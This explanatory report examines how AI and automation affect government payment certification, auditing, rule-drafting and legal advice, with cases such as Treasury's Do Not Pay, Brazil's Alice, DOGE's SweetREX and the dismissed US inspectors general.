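Treasury also expanded Do Not Pay, a service that lets agencies check payees against databases of dead people, ineligible organisations and invalid bank accounts. It screened 2.3 billion records in fiscal 2026, up from 641 million a year earlier. The share of federal programmes with access rose from 4% to 99%. But in May 2026 Linda Miller, a former federal oversight official, wrote for Federal News Network that fewer than 10% of agencies used Treasury's payment-integrity tools, partly because of slow legal paperwork and old computer systems.

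### Which of these checks use AI?

Almost none of this requires AI. GAO describes Do Not Pay as a "centralized data-matching service". The death check compares payees with the Social Security Administration's list of people who have died, which according to Miller has more than 142 million records going back to 1899. The taxpayer number check, which became fully operational on 30 September 2026, tests whether a number is present and correctly formatted. Checking accounting codes requires looking them up, and checking an account balance requires arithmetic. Treasury now also validates who owns a bank account, which can be done by comparing records.

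The clearest use of AI is against cheque fraud. Miskell said that Treasury uses machine learning, which finds patterns in past examples, to spot suspicious cheques in near real time and recover the money from banks faster. She credited this work with preventing and recovering more than $1.9 billion over fiscal 2024 and 2025. This fraud happens after an agency has certified the payment, so detecting it does not replace any of the certifying officer's work. Paper cheques are also disappearing. Trump ordered Treasury to stop issuing them by the end of September 2025, and according to Miller the change was largely complete by then.

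Payment systems can therefore become far more automated with little AI, as they did in Dutch tax and benefits offices. AI is more likely to matter in work that database checks can't do, such as deciding whether an invoice is plausible or whether a grant recipient has kept to the terms.

### Refusing to stop a payment

David Lebryk's refusal to stop payments is the best-known refusal by a Treasury official in recent years. Lebryk, a career official with more than thirty years at the department, oversaw the Bureau of the Fiscal Service. On 31 January 2025, the Washington Post reported that he was leaving after a dispute over access to the payment systems with allies of Elon Musk, who was then running DOGE. The New York Times later reported that, in emails, the newcomers at Treasury had sought to hold back payments from USAID, the main US foreign aid agency. Lebryk replied that he didn't believe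 Treasury had the legal authority to stop a payment that an agency had certified.

The statute gives him a good argument. It requires the disbursing official to check a voucher's form, certification and arithmetic, and doesn't mention whether the president still supports the programme. But it also allows payment only on a certified voucher, which doesn't necessarily mean Treasury must pay every certified voucher at once. The administration could also argue that officials at both the agency and Treasury answer to the president. Treasury told Congress that the new team had read-only access and that its review hadn't delayed payments such as Social Security.

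The inspector general's audit found that, on the day the Post published its story, Fiscal Service staff mistakenly gave a Treasury employee permission to change, not just read, the database behind the certification system. They corrected the error the next day, and nobody used the extra access because the employee didn't open the database until 5 February. The audit also found that a Treasury employee with access to the payment systems had emailed names and payment amounts to another agency without properly encrypting them. The auditors found no evidence of fraud, but anyone who can change a payment database may be able to bypass the certifying officer.

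Lebryk's dispute also shows that a certifying officer can refuse to send money out but can't make the government pay what it owes. If an agency head tells staff not to submit a voucher, there is nothing for the officer to certify or Treasury's software to screen. Trump had ordered a pause in foreign development aid on 20 January, and agencies could carry it out by not sending payments. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated, but enforcing it is up to GAO, Congress and the courts.

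### The British written direction

In Britain, a department's accounting officer can object before the department commits to spending. The accounting officer is usually the department's top civil servant and answers to Parliament for how it uses public money. The Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, requires spending to be within the department's legal powers and Parliament's authorisation, meet the standards expected of public bodies, offer value for money and be feasible. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan fails any of these four tests has to ask for a written direction. The minister can then order the department to go ahead, and takes responsibility for the decision. The head of the National Audit Office receives a copy of the direction, and the department normally publishes the letters.

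In 2015 Richard Heaton, the accounting officer at the Cabinet Office, asked ministers for a direction before paying a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. They told him to pay, and the charity closed within weeks. In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft of the Home Office said he couldn't conclude that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would be value for money, because the evidence that it would deter others was too uncertain. The home secretary, Priti Patel, directed him to proceed. A new government cancelled the scheme in 2024 and put its cost at about £700 million.

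The accounting officer is weaker than the American certifying officer in one respect, because a minister can overrule the accounting officer's objection with a letter. But the accounting officer objects to the whole plan, early enough that stopping it would still save most of the money. The objection also leaves a public record of who wanted the spending and who advised against it. Lebryk had no equivalent procedure. If American law had let officials demand a written order before holding back a certified payment, Congress could at least have found out promptly who gave the order and why.

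AI could draft an accounting officer's assessment, and might do it well. Replacing the officer would save very little, because ministers issue only a handful of directions in most years. A direction is embarrassing because a senior official has publicly declined to take responsibility for the minister's plan, and replacing the officer would remove that embarrassment. A minister would find it much easier to ignore a low score from a program, or could ask the department to adjust the program.

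### Which steps go first

Agencies are already handing preparation and routine verification to software, and cost is enough to explain why. A computer can cheaply check a billion names against a list of people who have died, which would be impossible by hand. An agency that wants to automate more will probably start with comparing orders, deliveries and invoices, where AI could restore some of the individual checking that agencies gave up in the 1960s because it cost too much.

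Software is also beginning to make recommendations. Miskell said that Treasury was developing better risk indicators to help agencies interpret the results of its screening. Treasury also wants Congress to let Do Not Pay run yes-or-no checks against tax records, such as whether someone's income was below a certain limit in a given year. These checks would test whether a payee qualifies for the money, not just whether the payee exists. They could catch far more fraud than the death check, but Robodebt also began with a comparison against tax records.

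The law still gives the decision to the certifying officer, but personal liability could encourage officers to leave it to the software. If the system flags a payment and the officer certifies it anyway, the officer will find it hard to claim later that the problem was impossible to discover. If the system flags nothing, the officer can cite the clean result as evidence of diligence. Following the software is safer for the officer in both cases, even when the officer has information about the payment that the software lacks. Officers could therefore stop using their own judgment even if the law and their posts stay the same.

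Of the official's tasks, signing will probably stay human longest. It takes very little time, and a program can't personally repay the government for an improper payment. Removing the signature would also require Congress to amend a statute, whereas an agency can decide for itself how much its officers read before they sign.

A bypass is more likely on the few payments that people in power care about. The executive order makes one easier by bringing more payments under Treasury's control, so someone who wants to stop a payment has fewer officials to persuade. In fiscal 2024 other agencies' own disbursing offices handled about 181 million payments worth over $1.5 trillion, or 22% of the money the government paid out. The order tells the defence, homeland security and justice departments to work on handing this task to Treasury, except for classified payments. There are good reasons to do so,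 including the duplicate payments that the auditors found.

Treasury already has software that can hold back a payment if the payee is on a list of dead people. The same software could use a list of programmes the White House wants to suspend, with very little extra work. Doing so would be much harder to justify legally, for the reason Lebryk gave. But until a court or Congress intervened, a certifying officer who had correctly approved a payment could not make Treasury send it.

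## Will government auditors be automated early or late?

Unlike a certifying officer, who examines a payment before the money goes out, an auditor usually examines it afterwards and may also ask whether the government should have spent the money at all. Software will probably take over most of the routine testing in audit offices fairly soon. Auditors' jobs should last much longer, because testing is only one part of an audit and a government that wants to weaken its auditor can do so faster by means other than automation.

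### Whom auditors work for

A national audit office reports to the legislature on whether public accounts are accurate and whether programmes achieve their aims. GAO does this job in the United States, the National Audit Office in Britain and the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) in Brazil. Governments can't easily remove the people who run these offices. The US comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president alone.

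An inspector general works inside a department but reports to both Congress and the department's head. The president appoints the inspectors general of the largest departments, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them. Internal auditors work for a department's managers and test whether its controls work. Their reports often stay inside the department, and managers who want to replace them with software have to persuade few people.

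Most government auditors can report that an action was wasteful or illegal but can't stop it. Some, including Brazil's audit court, can also suspend a tender.

### From a sample to every payment

Suppose a department makes a million payments a year and 0.1% of them, or 1,000 payments, are wrong. An auditor who checks 100 payments at random has about a 90% chance of finding no errors (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905).

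This may not matter much for an opinion on the accounts. An auditor who finds no errors in a sample of 100 payments can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the payments are wrong. Auditors can take larger samples, and they often sample large payments at a higher rate because errors in them distort the accounts more. But sampling is a poor way to find a particular fraud or recover the money.

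Software can test all one million payments. Suppose that 1,000 of them are wrong, and that the software catches 95% of those and mistakenly flags 1% of the correct ones. It would then flag 950 wrong payments and 9,990 correct ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be a real error. An auditor who used to check 100 payments would now have almost 11,000 to check. At half an hour each, the checks would take about 5,500 hours, or more than three people working full time for a year.

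Cutting the software's false alarms to about 1,000, or 0.1% of correct payments, would help far more than catching the last 50 errors. Newer AI might manage this by reading the file behind each payment and finding, for example, the contract amendment that explains an unusual price.

Even a perfect test covers only what somebody recorded. If an official and a contractor invent a roof repair and produce an order, an invoice and a delivery report that all agree, the payment will look normal, so someone has to go and look at the roof to discover the fraud.

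### Brazil's tender scanner

For years, Brazilian auditors have used a tool called Alice to read the notices in which public bodies invite companies to bid. Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira describe it in *Alice* as a continuous auditing tool, meaning it checks documents as they appear instead of once a year. Auditors can then question a suspicious tender, such as one that demands a certificate only one company holds, while the public body still has time to change it.

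The TCU, which assists Brazil's Congress, uses Alice, and so does the Comptroller General's office (CGU), which is part of the executive. According to Nova Lei Licitação, a Brazilian website about procurement law, the CGU uses Alice to examine more than 500 notices a day. This work has led to 206 preventive audits since 2024, covering purchases worth R$25.57 billion, and the first published reports credited this work with saving R$257 million. At 500 notices per working day, the CGU would examine about 125,000 a year, so it opened an audit for fewer than one notice in 500.

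Menezes (2022) found that Alice helped the TCU prevent about R$291 million of improper spending from 2017 to 2020, or roughly R$73 million a year. That yearly saving is around 0.06% of the R$119 billion of goods and services the federal government bought in 2021. It could easily justify a cheap tool, but it is small next to most estimates of waste in public procurement.

Menezes also found that Alice's warnings rarely led to officials being held responsible for fraud or corruption. One innocent explanation is that there is less wrongdoing to punish when the court stops a tender in time. But punishing an official also requires evidence of who wrote the suspicious clause and why, which a scan of the notice can't provide.

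The TCU has since developed a new version. TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a presentation for other audit offices, describes a pilot with eight organisations that analyses 1.5 million procurement items a month and quadruples productivity. But the TCU was promoting its own product, and reading tenders faster wouldn't necessarily increase the number of completed audits by the same amount.

The court has also built ChatTCU, a chatbot for its auditors and other staff. TCU reports transferring the source code more than 136 times, to other Brazilian public bodies and to audit offices abroad. Audit offices don't compete with each other, so a useful tool can spread among them quickly.

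### After the software finds something

Finding an unusual payment only gives auditors a lead. They also choose what to examine, obtain the documents, decide what the evidence means and publish their conclusions, sometimes against the government's wishes.

In November 2026 GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times a property's value for a warehouse near Detroit. The building turned out to be completely unsuitable for the detention centre the department wanted. Software could have compared the price with the valuation, but establishing that a building can't safely hold detainees is much harder for software. Someone also had to decide first that the purchase deserved an audit.

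GAO's own rules keep these later steps with people. In its *AI Strategy* (2026), GAO commits to keeping humans involved in critical decisions and accepts that AI can't replace site visits and other first-hand evidence. Staff must review any AI-generated content that informs an audit, trace it to sources they can verify, and disclose that they used AI. These rules are sensible because a department that finds one invented figure in a report has an excuse to ignore the rest.

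GAO published its first AI use case only in early 2024, and it still rates its maturity as "foundational" or "developing" in all five areas of the strategy. It hasn't yet built a process for tracking the costs and benefits of its AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2026) lists its tools. One searches and summarises the audits that federal grant recipients have to commission, and predicts areas of risk. Another sorts large collections of text, such as public comments on proposed regulations, by theme. Both tools do preparatory work, although predicting areas of risk comes close to recommending what to audit next.

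An audit office also needs records, and a better model can't analyse documents that an agency refuses to hand over. At a Senate hearing in November 2026, Senator Gary Peters accused the White House budget office of refusing to cooperate with several GAO audits. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* describes such refusals as a common tactic across the Trump administration. Agencies could also refuse to cooperate with a fully automated auditor, which would have no standing to raise the refusal with a senator.

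Some audit conclusions are legal judgments that the government will dispute. The Trump administration recently cancelled about $810 million of spending through a "pocket rescission", in which the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress has to act. GAO concluded that this broke federal budget law. The budget director, Russell Vought, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan", according to the conservative website RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026). A program could add up the cancelled money and could probably draft the legal opinion too. But GAO's opinion matters because Congress trusts the agency, and Congress would have less reason to trust a model if whoever controls it could change its instructions.

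### The dismissed inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general. They received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks. Eight of them sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their offices oversaw more than $5 trillion of federal spending a year.

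The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, with substantive reasons specific to that person. Trump fired inspectors general without giving either. Judge Ana Reyes called the violation "obvious" in September 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reports. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later. She held that losing 30 days in the job wasn't irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

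Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the removal of members of independent agencies. In June 2026 the court ruled six to three that Congress can't restrict the president's grounds for removing them, according to *Federal Court Defies Supreme Court, Rules Trump Can't Fire DEI Officers* (2026), a conservative commentary from PJ Media. The law on removing inspectors requires only notice and reasons, so it may survive that ruling, but Congress would now find it harder to strengthen their protection. In July Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The inspectors might still get the back pay they asked for, but she has already refused to order their return.

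A court ruled that a president had broken the law by firing the inspectors, but they still lost their jobs. Firing them took one email, while automating eight audit offices would take years, and the administration would have to buy the software, connect it to old systems and explain to Congress what it was doing.

The dismissals removed the inspectors general but left their audit staff in place. Their offices still publish awkward findings, such as those in the 2026 audit of Treasury's payment systems. But an inspector general decides what the staff examine, and between March and May 2025 Trump nominated new ones for four of the eight agencies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also launched an overhaul of his department's inspector general's office. House Oversight Democrats (2025) objected in a letter to him, quoting experts who called the overhaul an assault on oversight.

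AI could make a loyal inspector general more useful to a president. Software that tests every payment works best on benefit claims and invoices, because agencies already store them in databases. It is much worse at finding out why a cabinet secretary chose a particular contractor. An inspector general who wanted to avoid embarrassing the department could therefore buy excellent fraud-detection software, report large savings every year and look busier than before, while rarely examining the leadership's decisions. There is no good evidence that this has happened yet, but counts of audits or of money saved wouldn't reveal it.

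### Choosing the head of GAO

The president can't order GAO to replace its auditors with software, because GAO's own governance board approves its AI tools. But the president does nominate GAO's head, the comptroller general, and the post has had no permanent holder since Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025.

On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy at the budget office, to lead GAO. Vought has said that GAO "shouldn't exist". The Senate committee approved the nomination by eight votes to seven on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, and Republicans hoped to confirm him before Democrats took over the Senate in January. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, kept the nomination out of a group vote on many nominees.

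The two sides disagree about whether the process was proper. A commission of ten members of Congress is supposed to recommend at least three candidates. Dodaro and another former comptroller general argue that the commission must produce the list jointly. RedState answers that the statute doesn't explicitly require bipartisan agreement, and that the six Republican members submitted three names. Democrats complained that they had less than 24 hours to suggest their own. Ueland told senators he wouldn't be a "lackey". A nominee's past employer doesn't determine how he would act with a 15-year term and no need to please anyone.

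In a letter, 540 former GAO employees explained why the choice matters even if he is scrupulous. They warned that career staff could keep producing rigorous work but lose the credibility that makes it useful to Congress. In that case, GAO would decline even though it kept its people and powers, and AI would not be the cause.

At an event in April, Ueland suggested using AI to check whether executive orders and budget office memos match the president's intentions, according to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*. That would be a kind of automated audit on the president's behalf. GAO checks whether the executive branch is following laws that Congress passed, but much the same software could do either job.

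### Does more AI mean more auditors?

Each AI system that an agency adopts gives auditors something new to examine. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by GAO, found that the US tax agency had 126 active AI use cases in June 2025. The public inventory left out 65 of them because they were too sensitive or still in research and development. GAO can ask for the full list, but journalists and academics can't easily examine systems they don't know about. GAO's strategy includes training staff to audit other agencies' AI. When Ledingham and colleagues simulated redesigned British civil service jobs, the share of time spent on checking also rose.

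AI also lets each auditor do more. Lindsey Saul, GAO's chief data officer, says AI tools are helping the agency keep up with a growing volume of requests from Congress, according to Federal News Network's *GAO leans into AI as research tool*. While requests keep growing, faster work will probably lead to more audits rather than fewer auditors. Jobs in internal audit units are more vulnerable, since managers there can decide they have enough audits and cut staff to save on salaries.

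National audit offices have a good financial case for keeping their staff. GAO recently reported $62.5 billion in financial benefits to the government in one fiscal year, far more than the agency costs to run. The figure is GAO's own, but even if the true figure were a tenth of that, cutting auditors to save money would be a bad bargain.

But a greater need for auditors doesn't guarantee money to pay them. Vought has pointed out that Congress itself recently tried to cut GAO's spending. In 2025, while the number of AI systems in US agencies was growing rapidly, Trump dismissed the inspectors general who would have audited many of them.

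## How much rule-making and legislation is already drafted with AI?

Some agencies now use AI to sort public comments and write first drafts of rules. Outsiders can trace very few published regulations or laws to AI, partly because an agency can publish a rule without disclosing whether AI wrote the first draft.

### From an idea to a binding rule

Suppose the US Transportation Department wants freight railways to inspect their brakes more often. Officials first choose the policy, such as an inspection every 30 days instead of every 90. They find a statute that lets the department require this, and draft the text that will go into the Code of Federal Regulations. They also write a preamble with the reasons, evidence and expected costs.

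The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the more important drafts. The department then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, and anyone can comment. Officials read the comments, reply to the significant ones, change the text if a comment persuades them, and send the final rule to OIRA for clearance before publishing it.

Agencies have built or tested AI tools for almost every step of rulemaking. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents to rescind them, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Transportation Department has tried a Google model on the text and preamble of rules, and several agencies use AI to process public comments. There is little public evidence that the Office of Information and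 Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) uses AI when it clears rules.

### The Transportation Department's 20-minute draft

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to write regulations with its version of Gemini, Google's language model. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed keywords and got a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text for the Code of Federal Regulations, the part that railways and airlines have to obey.

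According to attendees, the presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, while staff did the rest. That may be true measured by word count, since the preamble is often much longer than the rule itself. But choosing between 30 days and 60 days, for example, can take months of work, even though the choice takes up very little space in the finished document.

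Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. He told colleagues, "we want good enough." Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

These accounts come from meeting notes and six employees, so they are good evidence of what the department's leaders wanted but weaker evidence of what the department has done. One employee said the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI rule-writing across the government, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one dismissed it as marketing.

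### The deregulation tool

DOGE had built a more elaborate system in 2025, called SweetREX after Christopher Sweet, one of its associates. The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* quotes a presentation dated 1 July 2025 that The Washington Post obtained. DOGE wanted to analyse roughly 200,000 federal regulations and estimated that about 100,000 could be cut.

The transparency group Democracy Forward later obtained DOGE's instructions to staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The records, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describe a spreadsheet with one row for each section of a regulation. The model receives the section and the related statutes, judges whether the law requires the section, and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Policy staff agree or disagree with the recommendation. The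 software then drafts the repeal documents, which lawyers edit and send to OIRA. After the public comments, the software groups the comments by argument, staff select which arguments to use, and they receive a draft of the final rule by email within minutes.

DOGE told staff that they would make all the decisions, but also to treat deletion as "the default case". Officials could accept a proposed deletion by selecting "agree", but had to explain why in three or four sentences if they wanted to keep the section. One sentence was enough to delete a section that the software had recommended keeping. Accepting 150 proposed deletions would take 150 clicks, while rejecting them would take around 500 sentences. Lawyers would join the discussions "when they are available".

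The model did legal research, but it also recommended policy. Some of its nine criteria were legal, such as whether a regulation went beyond the statute. Others involved policy choices, such as whether a regulation's costs to private parties seemed to outweigh its public benefits, or whether it impeded innovation.

DOGE's estimates of the time saved look unreliable. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that DOGE expected the tool to cut the review of more than 100,000 comments from about 36 hours to 2.4. Reading that many comments in 36 hours would leave about 1.3 seconds for each. Many comments are copies of the same letter, which would speed up the review, but a former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry.

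The tool's effects are unclear. The Post reported that HUD had used it on 1,083 sections, and a HUD employee told the paper that it sometimes misread the law. But people familiar with the HUD records couldn't tell whether the department had written or rescinded any rule based on the tool's recommendations, and HUD's public AI inventory doesn't list it. DOGE also claimed that the tool had driven "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to The Independent. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that DOGE planned to have the tool write new federal statutes too, although Congress would still have to pass them.

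### Virginia, the Emirates and a Brazilian city

Virginia started with a narrower task. In July 2025 its governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered a pilot in which AI would scan the state's regulations and guidance for conflicts with statutes, duplication and needlessly complex language. State agencies would then decide what to change and amend the regulations through the usual process. Youngkin's office said then that the state had already streamlined 26.8% of its regulatory requirements and cut 47.9% of the words in its guidance documents, but those reductions came from a programme he had begun in 2022, so they don't show that the AI worked. It is unclear how many later amendments began with a suggestion from the AI.

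The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would link federal and local laws with court judgments and data on public services. AI would track the effects of laws, suggest amendments and help draft new legislation. The government predicted that this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster, but it did so before using the system. Ministers and rulers would still approve each law. It is unclear how many laws, if any, the system has drafted since. The country's Federal National Council is largely advisory, so drafting probably takes up a larger share of lawmaking time there than in a country where parliament can amend or block a bill.

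The clearest case of an enacted law is a much smaller one, a 2023 ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil, that stopped the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes it as the first law written entirely by AI. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, had ChatGPT write it and told his colleagues only after they had passed it. The case shows that legislators can approve an AI-written law without noticing, but the ordinance was short and uncontroversial, so it is little evidence of whether a model could draft a tax code.

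Other legislatures mostly use AI for supporting work rather than drafting. The French government built a model to help parliament deal with amendments. Schneier and Sanders report that by the end of 2024, 20% of staff in US state legislatures said they were using AI and another 40% were considering it. Those figures cover any use, from summarising a letter to drafting a bill.

### Sorting what the public says

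Analysing public comments is probably the most common use of AI in rule-making. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI for this, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. A popular campaign can produce hundreds of thousands of comments, and somebody has to find the few that contain new evidence.

The British government has tested Consult, its own tool for sorting consultation responses by theme. A language model reads the responses and proposes a list of themes, officials correct the list, and the model then assigns each response to one or more themes. In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers. Consult's F1 score against human reviewers was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

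An F1 score combines precision (*P*, the share of the software's labels that the reviewers also gave) with recall (*R*, the share of the reviewers' labels that the software found). The formula is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If both were 76%, the reviewers would disagree with about a quarter of the software's labels, and the software would miss about a quarter of the reviewers' labels. Human coders often disagree with each other, so some of these differences aren't clear mistakes.

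That is good enough to learn what most people are worried about, but less reassuring when a single comment matters more than the rest. Suppose 50,000 people complain that the brake rule would be expensive, and one engineer points out that nobody can inspect a certain valve without dismantling the brake. A model could defensibly file the engineer's comment under "cost", but that would hide the most important objection. US agencies have to answer significant comments no matter how many people make them, so average accuracy isn't enough to show that the tool is safe to rely on.

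### What a court would ask

No general rule of American law forbids an agency from using AI to write a regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can strike down a rule if it is "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that rationally connects the facts to its choice. The case was about the government's decision to scrap a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts, so the test also applies to repeals.

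Judges normally look at the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and its lawyers can't defend the rule with better ones later. Those reasons go in the preamble, so it was odd for the presenter at the Transportation Department to call most of what goes into preambles "word salad". If Gemini's preamble justified a 30-day inspection with a study that doesn't exist, or with data that better supported 60 days, the railways could ask a court to throw out the rule.

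A well-checked AI draft could pass this test, since courts don't require officials to type every sentence. Officials would find it harder to defend a choice based on model output they can't explain. SweetREX's early output included a percentage for how "noncompliant" each regulation was, but outsiders couldn't tell how the tool calculated it, according to beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government*, a repost of a WIRED article. Private contractors build many of these systems, and a June 2026 post on the legal blog Notice & Comment warns that government purchasing favours quick commercial deals, while rule-making law requires agencies to be open about how they reached a decision.

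No court appears to have ruled yet on the legality of using AI to draft a regulation. The closest case is a federal ruling from May 2026 about grants. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two DOGE employees gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They used its answers as the basis for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. One was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, which ChatGPT flagged because the massacre had affected Black civil rights.

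The court found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the equal protection guarantee. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had merely provided context, but the court rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. That reasoning would probably prevent an agency from blaming a model for a bad regulation, but the court didn't decide how much human thought a regulation needs.

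The claimants won partly because they could show the court what DOGE had typed, but people who challenge a regulation may not be able to get that kind of evidence. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, HUD withheld more than 100 documents about its AI review from Democracy Forward under an exemption meant for candid staff discussions.

### What is lost when nobody writes the draft?

Someone who writes a rule has to work out what it means. An official who writes "inspect every brake every 30 days" has to decide how the rule applies to a wagon that sits unused for six months, and might discover along the way that another regulation already covers parked wagons, or that the statute exempts small tourist railways. Gemini could produce a fluent sentence about parked wagons without anyone realising there was a choice to make.

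A proofreader could still notice that an exemption is missing, but proofreaders mostly check the text that is there. They also see the draft later, when the department's leaders already have a complete rule and expect to send it to OIRA that month.

AI can also find conflicts that people miss, since no official can remember every regulation that mentions brakes. Virginia's tool was meant to do this. It may be best for people to write the difficult provisions and for software to search for contradictions, which is almost the reverse of what the Transportation Department demonstrated.

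Slow drafting also gives other people time to object. During a year of drafting, another department may notice that the rule contradicts its own, or a safety engineer may persuade the leadership to drop it. But slow drafting delays good rules too. If a good brake rule takes a year to draft, trains run with worse brakes for that year. The law normally requires a comment period even when an agency writes a proposal quickly. But an agency can sometimes use a direct final rule, which takes effect without a separate proposal unless it attracts significant objections. DOGE's guide recommended this route only for routine, uncontroversial changes, but its tool drafted both a direct final rule and an ordinary proposal each time, so taking the faster route required no extra work.

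DOGE replied that automation would free lawyers and policy staff for "high-value work". This is a reasonable argument. Suppose a lawyer spends 80 hours drafting a rule and 20 hours checking it, and AI cuts the drafting to 10 hours. The lawyer could then spend 90 hours checking and produce a much better rule in the same time. But the office could also keep the checking at 20 hours and produce more than three times as many rules, or let some of the lawyers go and produce the same number as before.

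The Transportation Department had lost a net total of more than 100 lawyers since Trump returned to office, so it already had less time for checking. Zerzan told the meeting, "We're flooding the zone," which suggests he preferred producing more rules to improving each one.

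## Could AI replace the government lawyer who advises that an action is unlawful?

The Transportation Department's general counsel wanted his staff to write rules faster, but agency lawyers can also stop a rule, a payment or a military operation by advising that it is illegal. AI can do much of the reading and drafting behind that advice. It is a poor substitute for a lawyer who refuses to approve an action, because a refusal works only if the official can't get a different answer by asking repeatedly.

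### Why officials wait for a lawyer

Suppose an agency head wants to give tax records to the police, and the agency's lawyer advises that a privacy law forbids it. The lawyer can't block access to the records, but the staff who would copy them now know they might be breaking the law, and some will refuse. The advice may also come out later, as the 2014 advice on Robodebt did, and then nobody can claim to have acted innocently.

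Each large US agency has a general counsel, who works for the agency's head. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small part of the Justice Department, advises the president and settles legal disagreements between agencies. *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), a memo to the office's own lawyers, describes OLC's core function as giving "controlling advice" to executive branch officials. OLC also reviews every proposed executive order for form and legality, according to its website. Officials normally follow its opinions, though courts don't have to.

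An OLC opinion also protects the people who rely on it from prosecution. A former CIA general counsel called this protection a "golden shield", and Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* gives two reasons for it. Prosecuting someone for reasonably relying on an authorised government opinion would violate due process, even if the opinion was wrong. Prosecutors are also reluctant to undermine an earlier administration's opinions, because officials would then stop asking for advice. Eric Holder, President Obama's attorney general, agreed that waterboarding was unlawful but declined to prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith and stayed within OLC's guidance.

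The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has a lot of leverage because an official who has to do something close to a crime wants an opinion first, and OLC can decline to write one. Governments also have a reason to keep a human signature on legal advice, since an official who relied on a chatbot would have no authorised opinion to point to. A model could write the whole opinion, but someone with legal authority would still have to adopt it.

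In Britain, the Government Legal Department employs more than 2,000 lawyers, who advise most central departments and represent them in court. The attorney general, a politician who is also the government's chief legal adviser, has the final word on disputed questions. A civil service lawyer who disagrees can object internally and, if that fails, resign.

### Two refusals

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised a surveillance programme that collected some Americans' communications without warrants. He renewed it every few weeks, and the attorney general certified each time that it was lawful. In March 2004 Jack Goldsmith, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), concluded that part of the programme had no adequate legal basis. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in intensive care, so the decision fell to his deputy, James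 Comey, who refused to certify the programme.

Two White House officials went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft to sign instead, and he refused too. Bush then renewed the programme without the Justice Department's signature and agreed to change it only after Comey and other senior officials, including the FBI director, prepared to resign. Johnsen (2007), a former acting head of OLC, considers the threatened resignations the most dramatic of several controversies at the department in those years.

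Jonathan Jones, the head of Britain's Government Legal Department, resigned on 8 September 2020 over the Internal Market Bill. The bill would have let ministers override parts of the Brexit agreement that concerned Northern Ireland. Later that day a minister, Brandon Lewis, told the House of Commons that the bill would break international law "in a very specific and limited way". In November the House of Lords voted to remove the offending clauses, and the government dropped them in December after reaching a deal with the European Union.

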